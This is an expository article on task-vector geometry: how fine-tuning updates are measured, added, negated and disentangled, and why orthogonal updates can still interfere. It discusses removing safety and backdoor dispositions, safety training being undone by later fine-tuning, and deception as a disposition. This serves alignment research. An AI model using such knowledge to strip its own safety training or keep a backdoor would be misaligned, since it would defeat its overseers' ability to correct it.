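# Task-Vector Geometry of Safety and Misalignment Fine-Tuning

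## What fine-tuning changes in a model

Task-vector geometry is the study of the directions in which training moves a neural network's weights. A language model is a very large function whose adjustable numbers are called weights, and each round of training changes them. The changes from one round, listed in a fixed order, form a vector with a length and a direction. Researchers can measure the angle between two such vectors, add them together, or subtract one from a model's weights. In AI safety, they do this mostly to study tendencies that training has given a model, such as refusing harmful requests or obeying a hidden trigger, and to find out how easily later training or a deliberate edit can remove them.

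GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has about 175 billion weights. These are stored in matrices, many of them 12,288 numbers wide, and the model computes by multiplying its internal signals by one matrix after another. To compare two versions of the model, we can join all the matrices into a single vector of 175 billion entries. Each version is then a point in a space with 175 billion dimensions, and training moves the model from one point to another.

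Most of that movement happens in pretraining, when the model learns to predict the next word across a large body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller and narrower set of examples. It uses the same procedure, which measures the error on some examples, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it, and repeats. Safety training is fine-tuning that favors refusals and harmless answers. Developers usually mix it with training in following instructions, so an update labelled "safety" may include many other changes. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, dealt with this by studying two updates. The first was the whole difference between a base model and its publicly released aligned version. They produced the second by fine-tuning the base model on only the entries marked safe in BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and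 answers with safety labels.

### Dispositions and capabilities

A capability is something a model can do, such as solving math problems, as measured by its performance on tasks. A disposition is a tendency in how the model behaves, such as refusing harmful requests or obeying a backdoor. A backdoor is behavior trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) formally distinguishes capabilities from dispositions, which it calls "propensities". More of a capability never lowers the chance of success at a task, but too much or too little of a disposition can. Suppose a model that prefers red must pick the pot with more money, and the red pot holds $100 while the blue one holds $101. Even the slightest preference for red makes it fail. If the blue pot holds $200, the model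 can have a much stronger preference for red and still choose correctly. Each task therefore has a range of acceptable values for the disposition. The probability of success is, up to a scaling factor, the product of two S-shaped curves, one rising at the lower edge of the range and one falling at the upper edge. If the upper edge goes to infinity, the second curve drops out, leaving the standard psychometric model of an ability.

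Fine-tuning can change a model's dispositions while leaving its capabilities nearly unchanged. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), training made models more risk-averse in the cases where it worked. For every model tested, the trained versions' average score on MMLU-Redux, a broad test of knowledge, stayed within 0.015 of the original's. The same training also unintentionally increased the models' preference for short-term reward, so changing one disposition can change others even when capabilities stay about the same.

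The distinction between what a model can do and what it tends to do is hard to measure. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues describe a system that can assign staff to tasks efficiently but assigns them badly because of an age or gender bias. Its score drops although the ability is intact. The same would happen to a model that has become too ready to refuse exam questions. A lower benchmark score after an edit is therefore evidence, but not proof, that the edit destroyed a capability.

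### Task vectors and the angle between them

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, gave the change in weights its usual name. Write θ₀ for the weights before fine-tuning and θ₁ for the weights after. The task vector is

τ = θ₁ − θ₀,

one subtraction per weight. Adding τ to the starting model reproduces the fine-tuned model exactly, and adding λτ, with λ between 0 and 1, goes part of the way. Task negation is subtracting λτ from a model in order to weaken whatever the vector taught. The arithmetic needs models of the same architecture, since otherwise the entries do not line up, and in all of their experiments the models also shared the same starting weights. "Update" is the looser word, for the change that any stretch of training produces.

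To compare two updates one needs the inner product: multiply them entry by entry and add up the results. Take a toy model with three weights, (1.0, 0.5, −2.0). One round of fine-tuning takes it to (1.3, 0.9, −2.0), so the update is a = (0.3, 0.4, 0). Two other rounds, each from the same start, give b = (0.4, −0.3, 0) and c = (0.4, 0.3, 0). All three have length 0.5. Then

a · b = 0.12 − 0.12 = 0

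a · c = 0.12 + 0.12 = 0.24

Dividing the inner product by the product of the two lengths gives the cosine of the angle between the updates. The cosine is 1 when they point in the same direction, −1 when they point in opposite directions and 0 when they are at right angles (orthogonal). Here a and b are orthogonal, while a and c have a cosine of 0.24/0.25 = 0.96. Orthogonal updates can change the same weights. For example, a and b both change the same two.

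The example also shows why one might expect the angle to matter for removal. If we add a to the model and then subtract b, two weights have changed, but the model is still as far along the direction of a as it was before the subtraction. If we subtract c instead, 96% of that distance is removed. This arithmetic describes the weights, and a model's behavior is a complicated function of its weights.

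Cosines between task vectors tend to be small. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on eight image-recognition tasks and found that the vectors were typically close to orthogonal. The largest cosines were between vectors for similar tasks, such as classifying two different sets of satellite photographs, or reading digits and recognizing traffic signs.

In a space with very many dimensions, nearly all directions are almost at right angles to each other, so the overlap between two updates should be compared with what chance would produce. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) state in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that when an update points in a random direction among n weights, about d/n of its squared length falls inside any fixed subspace of d dimensions. (A subspace is the set of all combinations of a few chosen directions.) For a model with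 7 billion weights and a subspace of 7,000 dimensions, that is a millionth. By the same reasoning, the cosine between two random updates to such a model is typically around 1/√n, or 0.000012. A measured cosine of 0.05 is therefore about four thousand times what chance would produce, even though it corresponds to an angle of 87 degrees, which is nearly orthogonal. Much of the disagreement about whether two updates "overlap" arises because some authors compare the cosine with chance and others judge how close the angle is to 90 degrees.

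### Singular values, rank and LoRA

Treating the weights as one long vector leaves out their arrangement in matrices, on which much of the research on safety updates depends. A matrix turns an input vector into an output vector. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits any matrix into a sum of parts, each with an input direction, an output direction and a number called the singular value. Each part multiplies the input's component along its input direction by the singular value and outputs the result along its output direction. The input directions are orthogonal to each other, as are the output directions. The rank of the matrix is the number of nonzero singular values.

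A matrix with rows (2, 4) and (1, 2) has rank 1 because its second row is half the first. Its output depends only on the input's component along (1, 2) and always lies along (2, 1), so an input along (2, −1) gives zero. Its only nonzero singular value is 5.

The weight change from ordinary fine-tuning is rarely low-rank in this exact sense, because a little noise makes every singular value nonzero. People call it low-rank when a few large singular values account for most of the change. SVD can then pick out the directions that contribute most. Ponkshe and colleagues, for instance, decomposed the safety update of each matrix and kept the directions with the largest singular values. They treated these as the candidate "safety subspace", the few weight directions said to carry most of what safety training changed.

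LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, builds the restriction into the training. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze each original matrix W₀ and learn only a correction in the form of a product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes

h = W₀x + BAx.

If W₀ is 12,288 by 12,288 and the rank is 4, then B has 4 columns and A has 4 rows, so training adjusts about 98,000 numbers instead of 151 million. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. After training, one can add BA to W₀ or subtract it again.

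The rank could be surprisingly small. Hu and colleagues adapted two attention matrices in each layer of GPT-3 for WikiSQL, a test of turning English questions into database queries. Accuracy was 73.4% at rank 1, 73.5% at rank 64, and 73.8% when all the weights were fine-tuned, with variation of about half a point between runs. They also used SVD to compare what a rank-8 run and a rank-64 run had learned. The two runs largely shared the leading direction but not the others, which they took to suggest that the other directions were mostly noise. They did not expect a small rank to work for every task. For example, if the task were in a different language from the one used for pretraining, they thought retraining the whole model could certainly do better.

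*An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation* (2025) points out that only the change LoRA makes is low-rank, and the resulting matrix W₀ + BA may still have full rank. When a LoRA update produces refusal or a backdoor, it shows that a change of that rank was enough to produce the behavior. The update's low rank is not itself a finding about refusal or backdoors, because the method imposes it in advance.

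### Weight space and activation space

Everything so far concerns weights, which stay fixed while a model is in use. Activations are the values the model computes from an input, so they vary with the input. At each layer, the model computes a vector called a hidden state for each word or word fragment. In GPT-3, this vector contains 12,288 numbers. Both weights and hidden states can be described in terms of directions, so papers about "the direction" or "the subspace" of some behavior may mean either weight space or activation space.

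The usual intervention in activation space is steering, which adds a multiple of a vector v to the hidden state at a chosen layer while the model runs: h′ = h + αv. Researchers often compute v by subtracting the hidden states for one kind of prompt from those for another. Steering leaves the weights unchanged and shifts every hidden state at that layer by the same amount. A weight change ΔW instead adds ΔW·x, which depends on the incoming signal x, so fine-tuning can alter the response to some inputs while leaving others alone. The rank-1 matrix above, for example, treated (1, 2) and (2, −1) differently in this way.

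Researchers can translate a weight update into an approximate change in activations. In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) scale the update by a strength s and take the derivative of a hidden state with respect to s, which gives a steering vector. This approximation is linear, and its error bound grows with the square of s. The derivative also varies with the input, so they average it over a sample of inputs to get a single vector. The size of the error depends on how sharply the hidden states curve as s increases. A result about weights is therefore a reason to look for a matching result about activations, and vice versa, but does not establish it. Ponkshe and colleagues studied the two in separate experiments, comparing weight updates in one set and the hidden states evoked by harmful and harmless prompts in the other.

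The term "task vector" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Ilharco and colleagues use it for a difference in weights. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) use it in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* for something a model computes from a few worked examples in its prompt, without any training. Later work, such as *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), follows this second usage and extracts the vector from hidden states. These vectors are in activation space and have little in common with the weight differences beyond the name.

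### The puzzle of durability

Safety training is often fragile. A little further fine-tuning can undo it, even, as Springer and colleagues note, when the new data are as harmless as math problems. But it sometimes persists. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents trained first for safety and then for helpfulness. The helpfulness training made them less safe, but this effect was much smaller than in the reverse order, where safety training almost entirely overrode the earlier helpfulness training. Some backdoored language models have also kept their hidden behavior through safety training meant to remove it. All of these behaviors were learned in the same way, through small weight updates that reduced error on a set of examples, so it is odd that some are quickly lost in further training while others persist.

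One possible explanation for why some dispositions survive later training better than others is entanglement with capabilities, meaning the extent to which the weight changes behind a disposition also support the model's capabilities. Suppose refusal depends on changes that nothing else uses. Later training on math can then overwrite them without making math answers worse, and nothing in that training will restore them. Now suppose a backdoor depends on changes that the model also needs for math. Training that disturbs them raises the error on math problems, and if the training examples include such problems, the next steps push the weights back. Ponkshe and colleagues call safety "highly entangled" with general learning, but they ask whether a defender can filter harm out of an update and draw no conclusion about how long a disposition lasts.

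Task vectors offer a way to test the explanation, because one can measure both the angle between two updates and how much capability a model loses when someone removes a disposition to a stated degree. The model should lose little capability if the disposition's update lies in directions separate from those of its capabilities. If the two share directions, removing the disposition should damage the capabilities as well, and the disposition should be durable.

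## Task arithmetic and weight disentanglement

Ilharco and colleagues tested three operations on task vectors: addition, negation and analogy. None needs training beyond the fine-tuning that produced the vectors. Negation matters most for removing a disposition, but addition and analogy give some indication of how independently the vectors act.

### Addition, analogy and negation

Adding task vectors puts several skills into one model. Ilharco and colleagues summed vectors from the eight CLIP tasks, multiplied the sum by λ, and added the result to the original weights. Models merged from two vectors kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of models fine-tuned on each task alone. With all eight vectors available, the best merged model kept 91.2%, while a model trained on all eight tasks together reached 99.4% on the same measure. Although the vectors were nearly orthogonal, a likely reason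 for the gap is interference, meaning that one task's update changes the model's outputs on another task's inputs.

An analogy between tasks lets three task vectors approximate a fourth. If A is to B as C is to D, then τ_C + (τ_B − τ_A) should work as a vector for D. The subtraction cancels whatever A and B have in common. Ilharco and colleagues used vectors for queens, men and women to build one for recognizing pictures of kings. Before the edit, CLIP labelled none of the kings correctly. Afterwards, the smallest of three CLIP models labelled 30% of them correctly and the largest labelled all of them correctly, while accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, fell by about one percentage point.

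Negation starts at θ₀ and moves away from the fine-tuned model, to weights θ₀ − λτ that training never reached. The aim is to weaken something the model could already do before the fine-tuning, whereas undoing the fine-tuning would only return the model to θ₀.

For each of the eight image tasks, Ilharco and colleagues tried values of λ from 0 to 1 and kept the largest one that preserved at least 95% of the model's accuracy on ImageNet, the control task. The test therefore measures how much accuracy on the target task can be removed while limiting the loss on the control task. In the largest model, average accuracy on the target tasks fell from 64.8% to 19.0%, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 75.5% to 72.9%. A random vector with the same length in every layer only reduced target accuracy to 60.9%, so the drop came mostly from the task vector's direction. Gradient ascent, which trains the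 model to make more errors on the target task, reduced target accuracy to 3.9% but also reduced ImageNet accuracy to 16.3%.

Negation worked much better on some tasks than on others. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 76.4% to 2.7%, well below the 10% expected from guessing, so the edited model was systematically wrong about digits. Accuracy on a set of scenes such as churches and towers fell only from 68.3% to 50.8%. Ilharco and colleagues suspected that the scenes were too similar to ImageNet, but dropping the related classes from the control task made little difference. They found that negation lowered accuracy more on tasks where fine-tuning had raised it more. If a model already shows a behavior strongly, further training on that behavior changes the model little, and the resulting vector is a poor guide to where the behavior lies in weight space. This is a serious limitation for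 safety, because the dispositions one most wants to remove may be strong ones.

### Removing toxic text

The experiment closest to removing a disposition used GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned it on online comments with a toxicity score above 0.8 out of 1, which made 57% of its generated texts toxic. They then subtracted the resulting vector from the original model, generated 1,000 texts from the opening "I don't care if this is controversial", and ran a toxicity classifier on them. As a control, they measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. They chose the largest λ that kept perplexity within 0.5 of the original.

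In GPT-2 Large, negation reduced the share of toxic texts from 4.8% to 0.8%, or from about 48 texts to 8, while perplexity rose from 16.4 to 16.9. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments did worse on both measures, with 1.8% toxic texts and a perplexity of 17.2. Gradient ascent eliminated toxic text, but perplexity passed ten billion, so the model could no longer write. Negation worked less well in smaller models, reducing the toxic share only from 3.7% to 2.5% in GPT-2 Small.

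### Weight disentanglement

Ilharco and colleagues speculated that task vectors combine well because they are close to orthogonal. The theory of the subject begins with Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, who stated the requirement in terms of the model's outputs instead. Let f(x; θ) be the output on input x of a model with weights θ. Each task t has a task vector τₜ, a scaling factor αₜ and a set of inputs Dₜ, and no two of these sets overlap. The model has the task arithmetic property around θ₀ if, over some range of scaling factors,

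f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + … + αₙτₙ) = f(x; θ₀ + αₜτₜ) when x is in Dₜ

f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + … + αₙτₙ) = f(x; θ₀) when x is in none of the sets.

So on a picture of a traffic sign, only the traffic-sign vector affects the output, whatever other task vectors have been added to the weights. On a picture that belongs to none of the tasks, the edited model behaves exactly like the original.

Weight disentanglement is the same requirement expressed as a way of splitting up the function:

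f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + … + αₙτₙ) = g₀(x) + g₁(x; α₁τ₁) + … + gₙ(x; αₙτₙ).

Each gₜ is zero for inputs outside Dₜ, and g₀ is zero for inputs inside any of the sets. Disentanglement is equivalent to successful task arithmetic, so it doesn't explain why task arithmetic works. In *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) propose that it works because the model uses separate internal features for separate tasks, though they accept that this rarely holds fully in practice.

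Real models satisfy the condition only approximately. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measure the shortfall for a pair of tasks with the disentanglement error:

ξ(α₁, α₂) = E₁[dist(f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁), f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂))] + E₂[dist(f(x; θ₀ + α₂τ₂), f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂))]

E₁ is the average over inputs from the first task, and E₂ is the average over inputs from the second. Dist is any measure of the difference between two outputs. For classification, it is 1 if the predicted classes differ and 0 if they agree. Suppose that adding the second vector changes the prediction on 6% of the first task's images, and adding the first vector changes it on 10% of the second's. Then ξ = 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.16.

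The disentanglement error measures how often predictions change, not whether they are correct, so a model can be perfectly disentangled and still perform badly on both tasks. It also excludes inputs that belong to neither task, although the definition of weight disentanglement covers them. Checking whether an edit has damaged the rest of the model therefore still requires a control task.

### Why linearity is not the explanation

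An earlier hypothesis was that task arithmetic works because fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the output depends on them almost linearly. In that case,

f(x; θ₀ + τ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + τ · J(x),

where J(x), the Jacobian, contains the derivatives of the output on x with respect to each weight. The effects of two task vectors on the output would then simply add up.

To test this, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues put ordinary task vectors into the right-hand side of this formula, the linearized model. Accuracy on single tasks dropped significantly in every CLIP model they tried, so fine-tuning had used the nonlinear part of the network. To check whether task arithmetic nevertheless used only the linear part, they added the vectors for all eight tasks. In ViT-B/32, the smallest CLIP model in their study, this raised average accuracy from 48.4% to 71.4%. In the linearized version of the same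 model, accuracy reached only 57.1%, a little over a third of the gain.

Negation, by contrast, worked better in the linearized model. Subtracting ordinary task vectors from ViT-B/32 lowered its average target accuracy from 48.4% to 24.0% and its control accuracy from 63.4% to 60.7%. Subtracting the same vectors in the linearized model lowered target accuracy to 14.8%, with nearly the same control accuracy. The linearized model had a lower disentanglement error over a wider range of scaling factors, but it was less accurate on the individual tasks. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues recovered most of that lost accuracy by fine-tuning the linearized model directly. With the resulting vectors, negation lowered target accuracy to 10.9% and left control accuracy at 60.8%, while addition reached 76.5%. This method needs roughly twice the memory in training, and two to three times the computation whenever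 the model runs.

Linearity therefore helps, but it does not produce disentanglement by itself. In a linearized model, subtracting one task's vector τ changes the output on another task's input x by −τ · J(x), and linearity does not make this product zero. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-Tuning* (Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi, 2025) makes this point and adds the condition that τ · J(x) = 0 for every input x of every other task.

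### Where disentanglement holds, and where it comes from

In CLIP, the disentanglement error is small near the starting weights and grows once the scaling factors exceed 1. The small error is partly trivial, because when both factors are zero, all the models in the formula are identical and the error must be zero. Disentanglement is useful only if the error stays low far enough from the starting weights for the vectors to have a real effect. It does in CLIP, where Ilharco and colleagues found that factors between 0.3 and 0.5, well below 1, were often close to the best for adding vectors together.

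A second-order expansion shows why the property breaks down at larger scaling factors. The lowest-order term that involves both vectors is α₁α₂ τ₁ᵀH(x)τ₂, where H(x) is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. This term quadruples when both factors double, and because the fine-tuning runs were separate, neither constrained it. It is usually too weak to change the model's predicted class when the factors are small, but not when they are larger. This is consistent with the finding that task arithmetic works better after fine-tuning with a low learning rate, which changes the weights less. It is also consistent with larger models being more disentangled, which Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues suggest is because each of their weights has to move less to fit the same examples.

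A network does not have this property before pretraining. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues repeated the addition experiment with randomly initialized networks. A ViT-B/32 fine-tuned separately on each task averaged 48.5% accuracy. When they added the eight task vectors, accuracy fell to 5.5%, barely above the untrained network's 5.3%. The linearized version also failed, averaging 27.8% on single tasks and 3.8% after addition, which is further evidence that linearity is not enough for task arithmetic.

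They also studied how training on one image affects the output on another. In a linearized model, this depends on the inner product of the two images' Jacobians. They computed a matrix of these inner products for satellite photographs and pictures of cars, then broke it into components. In pretrained CLIP, the components that represented the satellite task were significantly stronger on satellite photographs than on cars. Randomly initialized networks showed much less of this separation. They left open how pretraining produces it.

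How well a disposition can be disentangled therefore depends on what the model has already learned to tell apart. Separating digits from cars is very useful in pretraining on images and captions, but separating honest answers from correct ones may be much less useful in pretraining a language model.

### What later work has added

Most of the work since then has looked for fine-tuning methods that yield better-behaved vectors. The condition that Iurada and colleagues added is hard to enforce directly, because someone training on one task rarely has the data for all the others. Their method, TaLoS, instead trains only the weights to which the model's output is least sensitive. It finds them using the diagonal of the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how strongly small weight changes alter the model's output probabilities. These weights are much the same for different tasks. When Iurada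 and colleagues identified the least sensitive 10% with data from one task and deleted them, the model kept its accuracy on the others too. TaLoS updates between 1% and 10% of the weights. On ViT-B/32, it matched linearized fine-tuning at negation and took about a quarter of the time per training step.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Optimization Stagnation*, improve the scaling instead. They learn a separate factor for each block of weights, use the factors to update the model, recompute its difference from the pretrained weights and repeat. They also report results for an earlier method that penalizes the product of the task vector and the Jacobian during training, and get their best results by combining it with their own.

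| Negation in CLIP ViT-B/32 | Results from | Target accuracy | Control accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues | 48.4% | 63.4% |
| Ordinary task vector | Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues | 24.0% | 60.7% |
| Same vector, linearized model | Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues | 14.8% | 60.3% |
| Linearized fine-tuning | Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues | 10.9% | 60.8% |
| TaLoS | Iurada and colleagues | 11.0% | 60.7% |
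| Jacobian penalty | Wang and colleagues | 6.7% | 60.8% |
| Jacobian penalty and learned scaling | Wang and colleagues | 5.7% | 60.8% |
| Same, scaling learned from labelled data | Wang and colleagues | 4.1% | 61.0% |

An untrained network scores about 5% on these tasks, so the last two rows show complete forgetting, at least as measured by accuracy. For image classification, researchers have nearly solved the problem of removing one skill with only a small drop in accuracy on a control task.

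Tasks have proved harder to negate in language models. Iurada and colleagues ran the same test on T5, Google's family of text models. In T5-Large, ordinary negation reduced average target accuracy only from 51.7% to 41.5%, and TaLoS reduced it to 37.2%. They conclude that language tasks are inherently more difficult to negate without hurting the control task. But control accuracy under ordinary negation fell by only 0.2 points, although the test allowed a drop of 2.3, so damage to the control task evidently didn't limit the forgetting. The vectors may have been weak, as Ilharco and colleagues would expect when fine-tuning improves accuracy only slightly.

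### Dispositions without inputs of their own

The definition of weight disentanglement assumes that each task has its own inputs. This assumption holds for classifying digits and cars, but not for every disposition.

A backdoor has its own set of inputs, the ones that contain the trigger, so experiments on backdoor removal test whether subtracting its update changes the model's answers to everything else. Even here, the definition of weight disentanglement is a little too strict, because under it no other task vector may affect the answer to an input that contains the trigger. If a math problem contained the trigger, the model would have to solve it after the backdoor was removed as if it had never been trained on math, though a developer would want it to answer as the math-trained model does.

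Refusing harmful requests is a less clear case, because the set of harmful requests has a vague boundary. A question about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix could come from a poisoner or from a worried parent.

Honesty and a general disposition to deceive have no inputs of their own, because either can affect the answer to any question. If we let the disposition's set be all possible inputs, it violates the assumption that different tasks' inputs don't overlap. If we apply the formula anyway, only the disposition's vector may affect any output, so math training would have to have no effect. We could instead count only the inputs on which the disposition changes the answer. This satisfies part of the definition by construction, since the vector then has no effect outside its set. But that set may still overlap with the inputs of a capability, and for deception the overlap is probably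 large.

Negation can work even when the unwanted behavior isn't limited to particular inputs. GPT-2 can produce toxic text after almost any prompt, and subtracting a toxicity task vector still reduced how much it produced. This was a fairly easy test, though, because the control text came from Wikipedia, where toxicity is rare.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, ran a harder test using tasks that share the same kind of input. The model classified red or green digits as odd or even, and color could be a clue to the answer. They added one dataset's vector to the model, then looked for the multiple of a second dataset's vector that would best remove the second task while keeping the first. When color was informative in only one of the datasets, negation reduced accuracy on the second task to 50.3%, the level of guessing, while accuracy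 on the first stayed at 95.0%. When odd digits were mostly red in both datasets, the best multiple was zero, because any subtraction that hurt the second task also hurt the first.

Li and colleagues also proved a corresponding result for a simplified one-layer transformer, without assuming linearity. In their model, a single pattern determines the label in each task, and the inner product of two tasks' patterns measures how closely the tasks agree. Negation can remove one task and spare the other if this inner product is zero or negative. A positive inner product must be small for this to work. The result therefore depends on whether the two tasks push the output in the same direction, which tasks with shared inputs may or may not do.

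This suggests how to adapt the definition to dispositions. Instead of separate inputs, we can require separate scores. Let m score an answer for mathematical skill and h score it for honesty, and let τ₁ and τ₂ be the corresponding task vectors. For every input x, we would want

m(f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂)) = m(f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁))

h(f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂)) = h(f(x; θ₀ + α₂τ₂)).

The honesty vector may then change any answer, as long as it does not change the skill score. The difficulty is finding separate scores for skill and honesty, because lying about a sum and refusing an exam question both lower a benchmark score. Separating the two would require measuring skill where the model has no reason to deceive, and honesty on questions it has shown it can answer.

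## Why orthogonal updates can still interfere

The angle between two updates depends only on the updates, but whether they interfere also depends on the inputs. The update for a disposition can be orthogonal to the update for a capability and still change the model's answer to every question that tests the capability.

### Two different conditions

Let τ₁ be the task vector of a capability, D₁ the inputs that call on it, and τ₂ the task vector of a disposition. The two updates are orthogonal if

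τ₁ · τ₂ = 0.

To first order, the disposition's update does not interfere with the capability if

τ₂ · J(x) = 0 for every x in D₁,

where J(x) is the Jacobian at the starting weights. This is the condition that Iurada and colleagues added to linearity. Liu and colleagues prove that if the model's output is linear in its weights, the condition is equivalent to disentanglement on the capability's inputs, because adding τ₂ then changes the output on x by exactly τ₂ · J(x).

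The non-interference condition depends on how the disposition's update relates to the capability's inputs, not on τ₁, the update from the capability's own training. Orthogonality is also a much weaker condition because it is a single equation, whereas non-interference requires one equation for each input, or for each input-output pair if the model has several outputs.

### Orthogonal updates that interfere

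The smallest example has two weights. Let f(x) = w · x, with both weights starting at zero. The Jacobian of the output with respect to the weights is J(x) = x. It doesn't depend on w, so the first-order condition is exact.

Suppose the capability consists of answering 1 on the inputs (1, 1) and (−1, 1). Starting from zero weights, gradient descent adds each input to the weights in proportion to the error on that input. The two errors stay equal throughout training, so the first entries cancel and the weights end at (0, 1). The disposition is to answer 1 on the input (1, 0). Training on that alone, again from zero, gives the weights (1, 0), so the two updates are orthogonal.

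| Weights | Output on (1, 1) | Output on (−1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability only: (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Disposition added: (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| Disposition subtracted: (−1, 1) | 0 | 2 |

Adding or subtracting the disposition's update makes both answers wrong. The inner product misses this because it is a sum in which the two errors cancel. The capability's update is half of (1, 1) plus half of (−1, 1), so

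τ₁ · τ₂ = ½ (1, 1) · (1, 0) + ½ (−1, 1) · (1, 0) = ½ − ½ = 0.

The dot products on the right, 1 and −1, are the changes that the disposition's update makes to the two outputs.

Orthogonality alone does not guarantee non-interference, so Liu and colleagues also assume that the Jacobians of a task's inputs cluster tightly around their average. A typical J(x) then points in almost the same direction as τ₁, so an update orthogonal to τ₁ is also nearly orthogonal to J(x). They argue that a model could not learn general patterns from a task whose examples pulled the weights in unrelated directions. The assumption requires the typical distance from the average Jacobian to be much smaller than the average's length. The example violates this, because the average Jacobian is (0, 1), with length 1, and both inputs' Jacobians are at a distance of 1 from it.

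The argument also assumes that the derivative of the loss is about the same on every example, which is doubtful for ordinary classification. If a model must output 1 for one class and −1 for the other, its errors on the two classes start with opposite signs, so the update points along the difference between the classes' average Jacobians. An input's Jacobian may be far from that direction.

### What a clear overlap shows

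The reverse inference is safer. In a linear model trained by plain gradient descent, every step adds multiples of the training inputs' Jacobians, and these Jacobians never change. The finished update is therefore a weighted sum of them:

τ₁ = c₁J(x₁) + … + cₙJ(xₙ).

Taking the inner product with τ₂ gives

τ₁ · τ₂ = c₁ τ₂ · J(x₁) + … + cₙ τ₂ · J(xₙ).

If τ₂ doesn't change the output on any of the capability's training inputs, every term on the right is zero and the updates must be orthogonal. So if the updates are not orthogonal, τ₂ interferes on at least one of those inputs. The formula also gives a minimum size for the interference, since at least one output must change by |τ₁ · τ₂| divided by the sum of the absolute weights |cᵢ|, or more. In the example these weights are ½ and ½. If the disposition's update had been (0.6, 0.8), the inner product would be 0.8, so at least one output would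 change by 0.8 or more. The two outputs would in fact change by 1.4 and 0.2.

Liu and colleagues use the same sum to explain why fine-tuning a linearized model tends to produce orthogonal task vectors. In such a model, each task vector is a sum of Jacobians, so the inner product of two task vectors is a weighted sum of terms J(x) · J(x′), with one input from each task. If all these terms are close to zero, the task vectors are nearly orthogonal and neither vector interferes with the other's task. This may be roughly what happens in CLIP, where Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that pretraining partly separates tasks in this way. The small cosines between task vectors would then result from this separation and would not themselves prevent interference.

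Experimental evidence supports taking a clear overlap between task vectors seriously. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that Xiong and colleagues (2024) increased the cosine between task vectors while holding each model's performance on its own task fixed, and that the merged model collapsed.

Even this direction of inference can fail when training changes only some of the weights. Suppose the capability is to answer 1 on the input (1, −1), and training adjusts the first weight while the second stays frozen at zero. The update is (1, 0). Let the disposition's update be (1, 1). The cosine between them is 1/√2, or 0.71, which looks like a large overlap. Yet subtracting (1, 1) changes the capability's output by

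−(1, 1) · (1, −1) = −1 + 1 = 0.

The capability's update is no longer a multiple of the Jacobian (1, −1), because freezing the second weight makes the update's second entry zero. The disposition's update changes both weights, and the effects of these changes cancel on this input. If the disposition's training had also frozen the second weight, the inference would hold again, because the Jacobian's second entry would be multiplied by zero.

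Restricted training is common. TaLoS adjusts at most a tenth of the weights. LoRA limits each matrix to a low-rank change whose input side starts from random values, so two runs are restricted differently. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, rescales the step for each weight separately, which also means the update isn't a plain sum of Jacobians. In a nonlinear network, the Jacobians change during training. A high cosine between two real updates is therefore a good reason to expect interference, but it doesn't prove it.

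### From changed outputs to lost performance

How much performance does an interfering update cost? Störk (2026), in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, gives an exact answer for a model with a fixed feature extractor and a trainable linear layer on top. Let φ(x) be the features of input x, and let Σ be the average of φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ over the old task's inputs. If the model had learned the old task perfectly, a later update Δ raises its squared-error loss by

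½ ΔᵀΣΔ.

This is half the average squared change in the output. It is zero only if Δ lies in the kernel of Σ, the set of directions that no input from the old task activates. In the first example, Σ is the identity matrix and the loss rises by ½. The two capability inputs span the plane, so the kernel contains only the zero vector and every nonzero update to that model affects the capability, whatever its angle.

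A large network has far more room to avoid interference, but nothing constrains the training that produces a disposition to stay inside the kernel of a capability, and sometimes it cannot. When two tasks activate the same direction but need different weights along it, Störk shows that no update can reach the best weights for the new task without some loss on the old one. Sharing the direction causes no loss if both tasks need the same weights along it.

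The matrix Σ also affects how orthogonality should be defined when merging models. Störk trained a separate linear layer for each of five rotations of a handwritten-digit dataset, then merged the layers. Merging with inner products weighted by Σ gave 88.5% accuracy, close to the 90.3% of the separate layers. The loss remaining after this merge was 0.032, compared with 0.38 for a merge that used ordinary distances between weights.

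In language models, Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Unraveling LoRA Interference*, locate the same problem within a single layer. If h₁ is the hidden state that an input of task 1 produces, and W₁ is the layer fine-tuned for task 1, then adding a second LoRA update gives

W₁h₁ + B₂A₂h₁.

The last term is the interference. Its size depends on h₁, so comparing only the two weight updates does not show how large the interference will be.

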